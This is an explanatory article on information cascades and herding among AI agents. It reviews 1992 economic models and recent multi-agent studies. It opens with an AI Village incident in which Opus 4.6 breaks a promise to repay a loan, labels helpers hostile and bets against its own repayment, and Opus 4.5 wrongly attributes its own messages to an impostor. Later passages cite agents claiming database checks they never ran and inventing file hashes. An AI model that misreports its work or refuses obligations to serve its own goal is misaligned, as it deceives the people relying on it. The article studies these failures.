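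Three people had pressed for repayment, but that was weak evidence that they were coordinating. The debt was real and public, and most of the people who wrote over the following day stood to gain or lose money depending on whether Opus 4.6 paid. People with money at stake would send similar messages even if they weren't coordinating. Failure-First's agents had treated a number and its copy as two separate findings. GLM-5.2 risked the opposite mistake of treating people with their own reasons as one source. In both cases the agents needed to know where the agreement came from, but they inferred this from the agreement itself.

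At 3:57 p.m. Opus 4.6 edited its notes, replacing an instruction to disregard spam with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The new wording covered anyone who asked it to keep its promise, including the people who wanted to help. Dozens of users paid the Ṁ10 that Manifold charges to send a message and urged Opus 4.6 to repay. One sent Ṁ5,000 and asked it to put the money towards the loan. The agents classed all these messages, even the offer to help cover the debt, as part of the campaign and as evidence of hostility.

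### Did the label cause the refusal?

floomf2653 sees a direct line from the break-in to GLM-5.2's warning, the change in memory and the refusal. The timing supports this. Opus 4.6 was looking for ways to pay on the morning of 6 August, and it edited its memory 33 minutes after GLM-5.2 had named the campaign.

But Opus 4.6 gave a different reason. At about noon on 7 August it wrote that it would not pass on the money even if someone sent it the full amount, because repayment would "directly contradict my goal". Its goal was to accumulate mana, and giving away more than Ṁ5,000 would have conflicted with that even without any pressure. It also bet on Manifold against its own repayment, which gave it another reason not to pay. The label may have made refusal easier to justify, or it may only have made a refusal that would have happened anyway sound respectable. A rerun without GLM-5.2's warning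 could help show which, but the village ran only once.

This part of the story comes from a single observer, floomf2653, who had been following the project for several days. floomf2653 links most steps to the recordings, so readers can check them, but warns that the timestamps are approximate and dates one event 5 August when the linked recording is from 6 August. AI Digest's pages confirm the loan, the theft, the promise and the refusal, but they do not mention GLM-5.2's warning and are themselves summaries written by a language model. The sequence of events is therefore fairly well established, but the claim about what caused the refusal is one person's interpretation.

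### Opus 4.5 disowns its own messages

The label had a clearer effect on Opus 4.5. While relaying messages on 6 August, it had forwarded a second Manifold user the request to send all the mana to the lender. When Opus 4.6 declined, Opus 4.5 told two other people but failed to tell this user, so their conversation ended with Opus 4.5 apparently supporting the transfer.

The next morning the same user offered to help pay off the loan. Opus 4.5 suspected manipulation, reread the conversation and did not remember writing its own messages. It concluded that somebody had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this without considering that Opus 4.5 might have forgotten, and the agents' draft article about the incident listed the impersonation as instance 66 of Pattern 14. The agents were using the pattern to decide what counted as an instance of it, so the growing count was weaker evidence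 than it seemed.

An agent that works from condensed notes will often fail to remember a message, so forgetting alone should not have counted for much. Suppose Opus 4.5 began with a 5 per cent suspicion of an intruder, or odds of 1 to 19. If it forgets half the messages it sends and would never remember an impostor's, then not remembering doubles the odds:

(1/19) × 2 ≈ 0.11

That is still only a 10 per cent chance. Now add the content of the message. By 7 August the agents' shared account was that the team was resisting a campaign to extract money. An agent that trusted this account might think an impostor 20 times as likely as itself to have asked for the transfer:

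0.11 × 20 ≈ 2.1

The probability of an intruder rises to about 68 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the shared account could have made an ordinary lapse of memory look like an attack. Relaying messages was part of Opus 4.5's work, and when it forwarded the request, GLM-5.2 had not yet described any campaign. The next day, Opus 4.5 judged that message by a story the agents had adopted after it was sent.

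The break-in gave the agent weak grounds for suspicion, since the intruder had used a token from an exposed file to enter a different agent's account on a different website. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* also records that the agent had earlier suspected that it had claimed to post a reply and never done so. It therefore had reason to know that its memory of its own messages was unreliable. Screen recordings from the previous afternoon, which floomf2653 later used, show the agent sending the messages.

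The agents also reinterpreted the payments that arrived after the break-in. They had earlier classed these payments as pressure, but their draft article described them as a spontaneous community effort to restore Opus 4.6's balance. floomf2653 points out that the accompanying messages asked Opus 4.6 to repay the loan. AI Digest's page on Opus 4.5 now mentions a reader's argument that the impersonation was really a gap in context, but its page on the July to November goals still describes the payments as "spontaneous community donations".

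## Herding: the cascade model and a test with 168,480 agents

The agents in these incidents could have avoided most of their mistakes with a simple check. But a group can also settle on a wrong answer when every member reasons well. Two economics papers from 1992 explain how and are still the usual starting point for research on *herding*, in which agents follow earlier agents' choices and discount their own information.

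*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people who arrive one at a time and choose between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. People can see which restaurant those ahead of them chose, but not their tips.

Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can work out the first person's tip, but her own tip for B cancels it out. That leaves only the 51 per cent in favour of A, so she goes to A as well. She would have done so with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

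The second person loses nothing by joining the first, but the people behind her don't learn what her tip was. If she had followed it, the third person would have chosen B, and so would the rest.

### Why a lead of two is enough

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, use a simpler model that is easy to apply to a shared record. In the model, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and agents take turns accepting or rejecting it. Before choosing, each agent gets an independent private signal, such as the result of its own search, which is right with probability p. Each agent can see earlier agents' choices but not their signals.

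Let p be 0.7. A signal that the claim is true multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a signal that it is false divides them by the same amount. Opposite signals cancel out, so an agent needs to know only how many more signals point one way than the other. If they balance exactly, the agent follows its own signal, as in Banerjee's model.

| Acceptances minus rejections so far | If the agent's signal says "true" | If it says "false" | What the choice reveals |
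|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts | Rejects | The signal |
| 1 | Accepts | Tie, so it rejects | The signal |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Nothing |

The last row is where the trouble starts. Two acceptances tell the third agent that the first two signals both favoured the claim. If its own signal says the opposite, the odds are still

(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3

in favour, so it accepts the claim anyway. The fourth agent cannot learn anything from that acceptance and faces the same lead of two, as does every agent after it. This is an information cascade. Two rejections start a cascade in the other direction.

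To find how often a cascade is wrong, take the agents in pairs, starting from a level score. Both signals are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which starts a correct cascade. Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which starts a wrong one. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair begins again from level. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155

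or about 15.5 per cent, however many agents follow. It seldom takes long to start. After ten agents, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.42⁵, or 1.3 per cent.

An agent working alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so it has good reason to follow the others. But a group can do better if its agents answer without seeing each other's choices and the majority decides. The majority is then wrong about 9.9 per cent of the time with nine agents and less than 2 per cent with 25. A cascade of a thousand agents is about as reliable as an independent vote among five.

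The cascade is also much weaker evidence than it looks. If ten agents in a row accept the claim, a reader who treats their choices as ten separate findings will put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1. The true odds are 5.4 to 1, because only the first two choices contain any information.

These figures depend on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) assume that an undecided agent tosses a coin. The second agent to accept may then have had a contrary signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade at p = 0.7 rises to 24.7 per cent. The group does better when undecided agents follow their own evidence, although the individual agent gains nothing by doing so.

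### How to break a cascade, or avoid one

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can end it. If everyone sees one outside finding against the claim, and it is as reliable as a single agent's signal, the claim's lead drops from two signals to one, so the next agent has a reason to use its own signal.

The 1992 paper includes a calculation of how occasional outside findings would affect a queue of 1,000 agents whose signals are right 75 per cent of the time. With no such findings, the group ends up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one finding per 1,000 agents raises this to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent. To reach 98 per cent in the bus example, an average of one agent in a hundred would have to check the vehicle register and publish what it found.

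The AI Village agents looking for the mailing list were far more stubborn than the cascade model's agents when people corrected them. The model's agents know that a long run of agreement may rest on two signals, so one credible correction makes them reconsider. An agent that treats every copy in its memory as further evidence becomes harder to correct as the copies accumulate, so the model is too optimistic about such agents.

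The order in which agents act also matters. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. Every later agent should defer to the first, even when its own signal conflicts. The whole group then has the first agent's error rate of 29 per cent, almost twice the 15.5 per cent it would have had if the first agent had been no better than the rest. A team in which the strongest model writes the first draft takes this risk. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research since 1992, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention an old remedy. According to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority.

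Both 1992 papers suggest hiding the first few choices until several agents have made theirs. If nine agents each record an answer before reading anyone else's, later agents that follow the majority will be wrong about 9.9 per cent of the time. But each of the nine has a 30 per cent chance of error because it cannot learn from the others.

### Do language models behave like the agents in the model?

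*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves that a sequence of language-model agents will herd in finite time with probability 1 under certain assumptions. The number of possible answers must be limited. Each agent receives its own text, which a language model reduces to one of a few values, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A separate program combines that value with the group's current belief by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Later agents see the action but neither the text nor the value.

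The theorem still holds if each agent passes its value on to a fixed number of agents after it. Agents further along see only the action that agent took, so limited sharing delays herding but does not prevent it. The theorem would not cover a record that kept every agent's evidence.

Jain and Krishnamurthy also point out that one agent with a limited context window can be treated as a sequence of agents, since it may no longer have the observations behind its earlier decisions. On that reading, an agent can fall into a cascade by following its own notes, which is a form of self-propagation.

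Agents built on the model Mixtral were used to illustrate the theorem. They had to decide from a stream of posts whether a user was spreading hate speech, and each reading was right about 80 per cent of the time. Two runs with different starting beliefs both ended in a cascade, one of them on the wrong answer, but two runs are too few to show how often this happens. A program also applied Bayes' rule for the agents, whereas an ordinary agent has to weigh other agents' opinions within the language model itself.

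*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests how language models weigh private evidence against the decisions of others. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each received one private clue, the decisions of one to three advisers, and the accuracy of each source. The study estimated from their answers how much weight the models gave each kind of evidence, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

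| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on an AI adviser | Followed own clue when evidence was tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.56 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models gave other advisers almost twice as much weight as their own clue when the evidence was weakest, but gave their own clue slightly more weight when the evidence was most reliable. The subject also changed with each level of reliability, so the legal wording may account for part of the difference.

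The agents' behaviour at ties is closer to the coin toss than to Banerjee's rule. The investment task has the same signal accuracy as the worked example, p = 0.7. If agents followed their own signal in 61 per cent of ties and otherwise followed the model, the probability of a wrong cascade would be about 23 per cent.

The models did not follow it in other respects. In the investment task, they chose the likelier option only 85 per cent of the time when the signals favoured it by only one. *Steering the Herd* (2025) also finds that language-model agents overreact to private signals that contradict their prior belief, and so need a stronger public belief before they enter a cascade. This can help the group because an agent that is overconfident in its own signal reveals that signal to every later agent, as the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains.

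### What a written entry adds to a choice

A shared document can record an agent's evidence as well as its choice. An agent that accepts the figure of 340 electric buses can add that it found the number in the vehicle register, or that its own search found nothing. If every agent did this accurately, later readers would see the signals themselves. The 2021 survey contrasts this case with one where agents see only earlier choices. When agents can see all earlier signals, the group's belief comes arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of agents grows.

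Stating confidence can have a similar effect. An agent that may write any probability between 0 and 1 will usually write a slightly different number for a slightly different signal, so others can always learn something from its entry. A few fixed options are less reliable. In one of the survey's examples, agents try to get as close as possible to the truth, with p = 0.7. If they can answer only 0, ½ or 1, the first agent picks ½ whatever its signal, because 0.7 and 0.3 are both nearest to ½. Everyone after it does the same, and the group learns nothing. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Adding only an "unsure" box to a shared checklist could therefore make matters worse.

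Written reasons help only if they report real evidence. Failure-First's agents wrote "verified against DB" without running a query, and o3 supplied hashes for files that did not exist. A reader who mistook these notes for signals would have joined the cascade more confidently than one who saw only a number.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that this gets worse as models improve, because their explanations sound more authoritative. In its tests, agents in different roles assessed applications one after another. Large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent of errors. When an agent described data as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents denied 23 per cent more applications than when the same data was described neutrally.

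High agreement is weak evidence of a cascade, because several copies of a capable model that read the same application will often reach the same verdict without influencing each other. Detecting a cascade requires knowing what the later agents would have decided if they had not seen the first verdict.

Every agent in the binary model also has a signal of its own, but when Sonnet created the empty mailing-list file, it had no evidence about the list apart from o3's request. Banerjee's full model is closer to this, since it includes people who have no information and copy someone who may have some. Later arrivals cannot tell whether a follower had a reason to agree, so they can mistake uninformed copying for support. In a shared record, an agent could avoid this by writing that it had not checked.

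Agents that share a model also break the assumption that signals are independent. They have learned from the same text and may misread the same report in the same way. Suppose that half the time all nine agents in the earlier vote receive one common signal, and the other half their signals are independent. The error rate of the majority is then

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9.9% ≈ 20%

which is worse than a cascade of agents with independent signals. Full disclosure doesn't fix this, because nine honest reports of one misreading are still one piece of evidence. Hiding early answers doesn't fix it either. A team of identical agents would gain more from giving its members different sources to read.

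### A music chart for language models

The largest test of herding among language models is based on a study of people. In 2006 the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which visitors to a website listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. The visitors were divided into separate "worlds". In the influence worlds they saw how many earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song, and in an independent world they did not. Songs' success was more unequal in the influence worlds, and the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another.

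Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated this design with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They used 48 newly generated songs, which could not have been in any model's training data, and gave the agents only each song's title and lyrics. Every agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres.

Each agent first saw the 48 titles and chose four. It then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In the influence worlds, the agent at both steps also saw how many earlier recommendations each song had, and its own recommendations were added to the counts before the next agent's turn. Popularity could therefore affect both which songs an agent read and how it judged them.

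Each model had 17 worlds:

| Type of world | Number of worlds | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Counts, with the most recommended songs first |

That makes 12,960 agents per model, or 168,480 in all.

The independent world shows what a model's agents recommend when nobody influences them. Hashemi and colleagues compared it with the influence worlds through each song's market share, its fraction of all the recommendations in a world. The first measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far the shares in an influence world depart from the independent ones:

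D = Σ p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share in the influence world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all 48 songs. D is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count so that a share of zero would not make D infinite.

The second measure, unpredictability, compares the eight influence worlds with each other. For each song, it averages the difference in market share over all 28 pairs of worlds. It then averages the results over the songs.

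An example with two songs shows why both measures are useful. Suppose each song has half the recommendations in the independent world, but one song or the other gets 90 per cent in each of the eight influence worlds. If the same song wins all eight times, divergence is 0.37 and unpredictability is zero, so influence has changed the outcome consistently. If each song wins four times, divergence is still 0.37 but unpredictability is 0.46, so early chance decides the winner, as in the cascade model.

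### How the models compared with people

Influence moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. On average, the 13 models diverged about nine times as far as humans under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. Models that answered without reasoning first diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as humans.

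The ninefold gap may exaggerate the difference between models and people. Even without influence, the models' recommendations were concentrated on fewer songs than the human downloads, with an average Gini index of 0.446 against 0.187 (0 means equal shares). Divergence rises steeply when a song that was rarely chosen without influence becomes a hit. A song that ends up with 40 per cent of recommendations adds 1.2 to the divergence if its share without influence was 2 per cent, but 2.4 if that share was 0.1 per cent.

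Unpredictability does not depend on the independent shares in this way, and the gap between models and people was smaller on this measure. Models without reasoning were a little more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were modestly above the human level. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people.

The effect was still large in absolute terms. With 48 songs, the average market share is 2.1 per cent. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, compared with 0.28 points between two random halves of the independent world.

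Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether a song's final popularity followed its independent appeal or the choices of the first 30 agents. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Independent appeal, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
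| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

Later agents can closely match the first 30 without herding if both groups would have recommended the same songs anyway. This may be what happened with GPT-5, because its early and late agents also agreed with the independent world. Under strong influence, Gemma 3 4B's later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, even though that ranking had little to do with what the model recommended on its own, so shared preferences cannot explain the match.

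More capable models generally herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a composite score of general ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. This contrasts with the position paper's finding that cascades strengthen with size. However, the two studies used different tasks, and only the song experiment included an independent world in which the same model chose without influence.

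The better models also tended to differ from the others in reasoning, size and training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ability from the effects of these. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to resist influence better on simple tasks like this one. They warn that harder tasks, or agents that can argue with and reward each other, could produce more herding.

### Recovering from a bad start

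In the basic cascade model, a wrong cascade lasts until new evidence arrives from outside. The people in Music Lab did better than the model predicts. To measure recovery, the researchers split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half. The later half agreed better with the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 human influence worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence.

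The language models did not reliably recover in this way. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Agents that stay close to their independent choices from the start have less to recover from, so a small change means something different for GPT-5 than for Gemma 3 4B. The worlds also ended after 720 agents, and a longer run might have allowed more correction.

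When agents could choose 12 songs to read instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for every model. An agent choosing four songs from a list of titles has very little evidence of its own at that point, so the counts can easily determine what it reads. Reading more songs gives it a chance to judge less popular ones on their lyrics. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, average divergence rose slightly.

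The comparison with people is approximate because the tasks differed. People heard music, decided how many songs to sample and downloaded the ones they wanted. The agents read lyrics, always assessed four songs and recommended them to others. An agent recommending songs might reasonably give more weight to others' approval than a person choosing songs to keep. On the other hand, people were more inclined to pick whatever was at the top of a list, so some of the human herding under strong influence may have been a response to position. In that case, the comparison understates how much more sensitive the models were to popularity.

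### From song counts to shared documents

The experiment measures how much a group's early choices determine its later ones. It cannot give a rate of false consensus, because musical taste has no correct answer. A song that becomes popular by luck moves away from its place in the independent ranking, but the agents who recommend it have not adopted a false claim. Measuring false consensus would require asking the agents a question with a known answer.

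A recommendation count also leaves out almost everything a document could contain. It shows how many agents approved of a song, but not whether they compared it with others or merely followed the count. In that respect it resembles the cascade model, where, according to the 1992 paper, the difference between acceptances and rejections can replace the entire history. It also resembles a shared file that lists a claim as "confirmed by 12 agents" without recording how they checked it.

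Some evidence suggests that agents herd less when they learn others' opinions through conversation than when they read a tally. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which a model read a summary of how many others had chosen each answer. When the agents instead had to infer each other's opinions from a round-table discussion, the herding shrank considerably and in some configurations disappeared. The redesign also made it harder for the model to guess the experiment's purpose, so the discussion alone may not explain the change.

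*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. How far a post spread depended on its content as well as on the network, and no single response curve described the agents' decisions. Herding rates measured with songs may therefore be a poor guide to how agents treat a budget figure or a claim that somebody has checked a database.

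## One false notice in six agent frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents adopt a false claim, which the song experiment could not show. The researchers gave the first agent in each of six teams a plausible but outdated notice about moving a project's data to a new source, then tracked how many agents adopted it. In five of the six teams, every agent did.

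The researchers planted the notice to represent an honest mistake, such as an outdated fact in a project's files. They gave every team the same notice because errors that agents make on their own occur too irregularly for a fair comparison of how teams handle them.

### Six teams, each with a reviewer

Each of the six teams ran on a different framework, a software kit for building groups of agents. One was MetaGPT, the simulated software company with a message pool. The frameworks fall into three layouts. In a chain, work passes from one agent to the next. In a star, a central agent (the hub) communicates with each of the others. In a mesh, every agent reads what the others write.

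| Framework | Layout | Agents | Who reads what | Average share adopting by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | Each agent reads the work of those before it | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | Later roles read several earlier documents | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | A supervisor calls one worker at a time and reads the result | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | A manager instructs the workers and collects their output | 100% |
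| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | All agents read a shared chat | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | All agents read a shared dialogue | 100% |

The layouts differed more in speed than in outcome. In the chains, the notice moved down one agent at a time. In the stars, adoption jumped as soon as the hub passed the notice to its workers. In the meshes, adoption took fewer than three steps.

Every team included a reviewer, but none had an obvious way to discover that the notice was out of date. Depending on the framework, the reviewer read the earlier documents, the conversation or the manager's instructions, all of which could already contain the notice. In LangChain the reviewer came last, so nothing it wrote could reach the other agents. Rejecting the notice could only have kept the final share down to 75 per cent.

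The researchers' counting method may have raised the figures slightly. Their program searched each agent's output for the notice and excluded cases where the agent rejected it. An agent that passed the notice on without comment could therefore count as having adopted it.

### Starting from the hub or from a worker

In the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, Xie and colleagues also compared giving the notice to the hub with giving it to a worker. The notice reached every agent in both frameworks when the hub received it, but when a worker received it, it reached an average of 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. The researchers conclude that a LangGraph supervisor acts as a barrier between workers, so an error spreads only if the supervisor accepts it.

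The worker figures are strangely low for teams of four. If only the worker that received the notice had adopted it in every run, the share would have been 25 per cent. A share of 9.7 per cent means that fewer than 0.4 agents per run adopted the notice on average, so in at least 61 per cent of LangGraph runs no agent did, including the worker that had it in its instructions. The same calculation gives at least 36 per cent for CrewAI. The supervisor can't have blocked the claim in those runs, because the worker never made it. The supervisor may not have called on that worker, or the notice may have been irrelevant to the worker's part of the task. The figures could also be averages over all the steps of a run, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

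A hub also has more authority than a worker. Its messages are instructions, and workers have good reason to follow them. The comparison therefore shows that an error in a hub's instructions is dangerous, but not how much of the danger comes from the hub's many connections and how much from its authority.

### Do more connections help or hurt?

Two other experiments had opposite results on layout. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used 500 questions that a team had answered correctly. The researchers forced one agent to give a wrong answer and counted how often the team's final answer became wrong too. They began with every agent connected to every other and removed links at random until only a chain remained. The final answer became wrong most often with all the links in place, and the chain reduced this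 by up to 19 per cent.

In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), however, the chain did worst. Its errors accumulated steadily from step to step, while those in the star and the mesh grew more slowly.

The difference may come from how the errors arose. When there is one forced error, each extra link lets another agent read it. When any agent may make a mistake at any step, extra links also let other agents compare answers and notice the mistake. A mesh would then be worse at containing a single convincing error but better at catching scattered ones.

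LangGraph and CrewAI both use a star layout, but in a later test by Xie and colleagues, false claims framed as authoritative reached the final product in every LangGraph run and in only 32 to 52 per cent of CrewAI runs, depending on the task. How a framework routes and summarises messages seems to matter at least as much as its general layout.

### The contagion equation

To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues borrowed an equation from epidemiology. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. In the next round it is

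sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round for any reason, such as checking a source or losing track of the claim. A neighbour of agent i is an agent whose output i reads, and the transmission rate β is the chance that one neighbour that has adopted the claim persuades i in one round. The symbol Π means that the terms for all such neighbours are multiplied together.

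The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for a mesh of five agents. An agent with one adopting neighbour then has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the claim in the next round. With two, it has to resist twice:

1 − 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.60

With all four neighbours, the chance rises to 84 per cent. Recovery hardly slows this down, since the estimate of δ is only 0.025. Take an agent that is already 40 per cent likely to have adopted the claim and reads two neighbours that certainly have. Its new probability is

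0.975 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.75

The equation counts every adopting neighbour as a separate attempt at persuasion, even if they all copied the same note. If agents behave this way, write-back can turn one unsupported entry into a false consensus.

But the researchers estimated these values of β and δ with a random codeword, not the outdated notice. They gave the codeword to one agent and recorded which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. A codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to doubt it and no way to check it. The recovery rates, all between 0 and 0.025, show only that agents seldom stop repeating a meaningless tag. A team would want to know how often agents drop a claim after finding it false, which this test did not measure.

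The estimates of β also range from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. If β described only how easily an agent adopts a claim, it should be similar in every layout. An agent in a chain must build on the work of its one predecessor, and may copy more of it than an agent that reads the work of four other agents. So β partly measures the layout, although the researchers present it as a property of the agents that is separate from the layout.

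### A threshold that fails for a chain

From this equation, Xie and colleagues derive a rule for whether a small error will grow. While few agents have adopted a claim, its spread depends on β, δ and a number called the spectral radius, ρ(A). A is a table of which agents read which, and ρ(A) measures how strongly the links feed a signal back into the team. It is 4 for a mesh of five agents and 2 for a hub with four workers. The error should grow if

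βρ(A) > δ

Measured coverage in the chain was 92 per cent, although the rule predicts that no error can grow there, however readily the agents copy it. The researchers' appendix defines the chain so that each agent passes messages only to the next. Nothing an agent writes can come back to it, so ρ(A) is zero.

| Layout (five agents) | β | δ | βρ(A) | Prediction | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
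| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | Growth | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | Growth | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No growth | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.85 or more | Growth | 82.3% |

The rule fails here because it describes growth that continues indefinitely, which requires a loop. A chain has no loop, but a claim needs to pass along it only once to reach everybody. If each agent had a single chance to copy the codeword, with probability 0.92, average coverage would still be about 85 per cent:

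(1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴) / 5 ≈ 0.85

The last row of the table makes matters worse for the rule. The researchers gave each neighbouring pair in that chain a 30 per cent chance of a link back. Even one such link raises ρ(A) to at least 1, so the rule predicts growth, yet coverage was lower than in the one-way chain. (There is a 24 per cent chance that no links back were drawn, in which case the two chains were the same.)

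This gap matters in practice because many real workflows run in one direction. ρ(A) is zero for any workflow without a loop, including the LangChain and MetaGPT teams as Xie and colleagues describe them. A developer who relied on the rule would have judged both teams safe from the notice, but it reached 89 and 100 per cent of their agents. The star and the mesh are so far above the threshold that they don't test it either. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

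### An instruction or a colleague's remark

The researchers put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which normally come from whoever runs the system. Developers want agents to follow such instructions, so the first agent did nothing wrong by believing the notice. The test of judgement began with the second agent, which read the claim in the first agent's work. By then the claim may have looked like a settled project requirement, especially if the first agent was a manager or had written the specification.

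In a separate set of tests, Xie and colleagues inserted one message containing a false claim into each run and checked whether the claim reached the final product. They tested the six frameworks on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge tasks. Plain false claims had success rates at or near zero in most combinations of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, at 46.7 per cent. Claims framed as authoritative, however, succeeded in at least 85 per cent of runs in every framework except CrewAI.

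These results can't be compared directly with the 100 per cent figures for the notice, because the message tests counted contaminated final products, while the notice experiment counted agents. The message tests also required agents to use tools or look things up, which could have exposed a false claim. Even so, the same kind of claim spread far more when it was presented as authoritative, so the teams were not accepting everything they read.

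Agents often make their honest mistakes sound authoritative without meaning to, as Failure-First's agents did with "verified against DB". A mistake with such a label may spread more like the authoritative claims than the plain ones, so honest mistakes may not be mostly harmless.

### Late corrections and a screening layer

Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to correct the longer a team works with it. This is plausible, because later documents build on earlier ones. If the team corrects a data source, it may also have to rewrite the design, the code and the tests.

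But their measurement doesn't establish that resistance to correction grows. They counted "polluted rounds", the amount of erroneous context that had built up before a correction. The count was 1.0 when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Each round in which a claim circulates adds to the count, so a later correction would tend to produce a higher number even if resistance stayed the same. The corrections also went to different roles, the architect at steps 2 and 6 and the quality-assurance engineer at step 4. To show growing resistance, the researchers would have had to report how many agents dropped the claim after each correction.

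The proposed defence is a program that sits between the agents, splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them and can check uncertain claims against a knowledge base. In its fastest setting, the program kept planted claims out of the final product in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent when each agent only reviewed its own messages. A version that detected false claims but did not block them kept planted claims out in only 3.1 per cent of runs, about the same as no defence.

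### Five hundred chains where the score improved

Another study seems to show the opposite of contagion. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They planted no errors in the main experiment. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

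The researchers split every answer into claims, compared the claims with reference facts and also had a language model judge them. They combined the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In the 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which measures agreement with the reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

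Even a perfectly supported claim scores above zero, because the formulas for both the comparison and the judge's verdict can approach zero but never reach it. A fall in the score from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore doesn't mean that the share of false claims fell from 42 to 27 per cent.

Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next to see what had changed:

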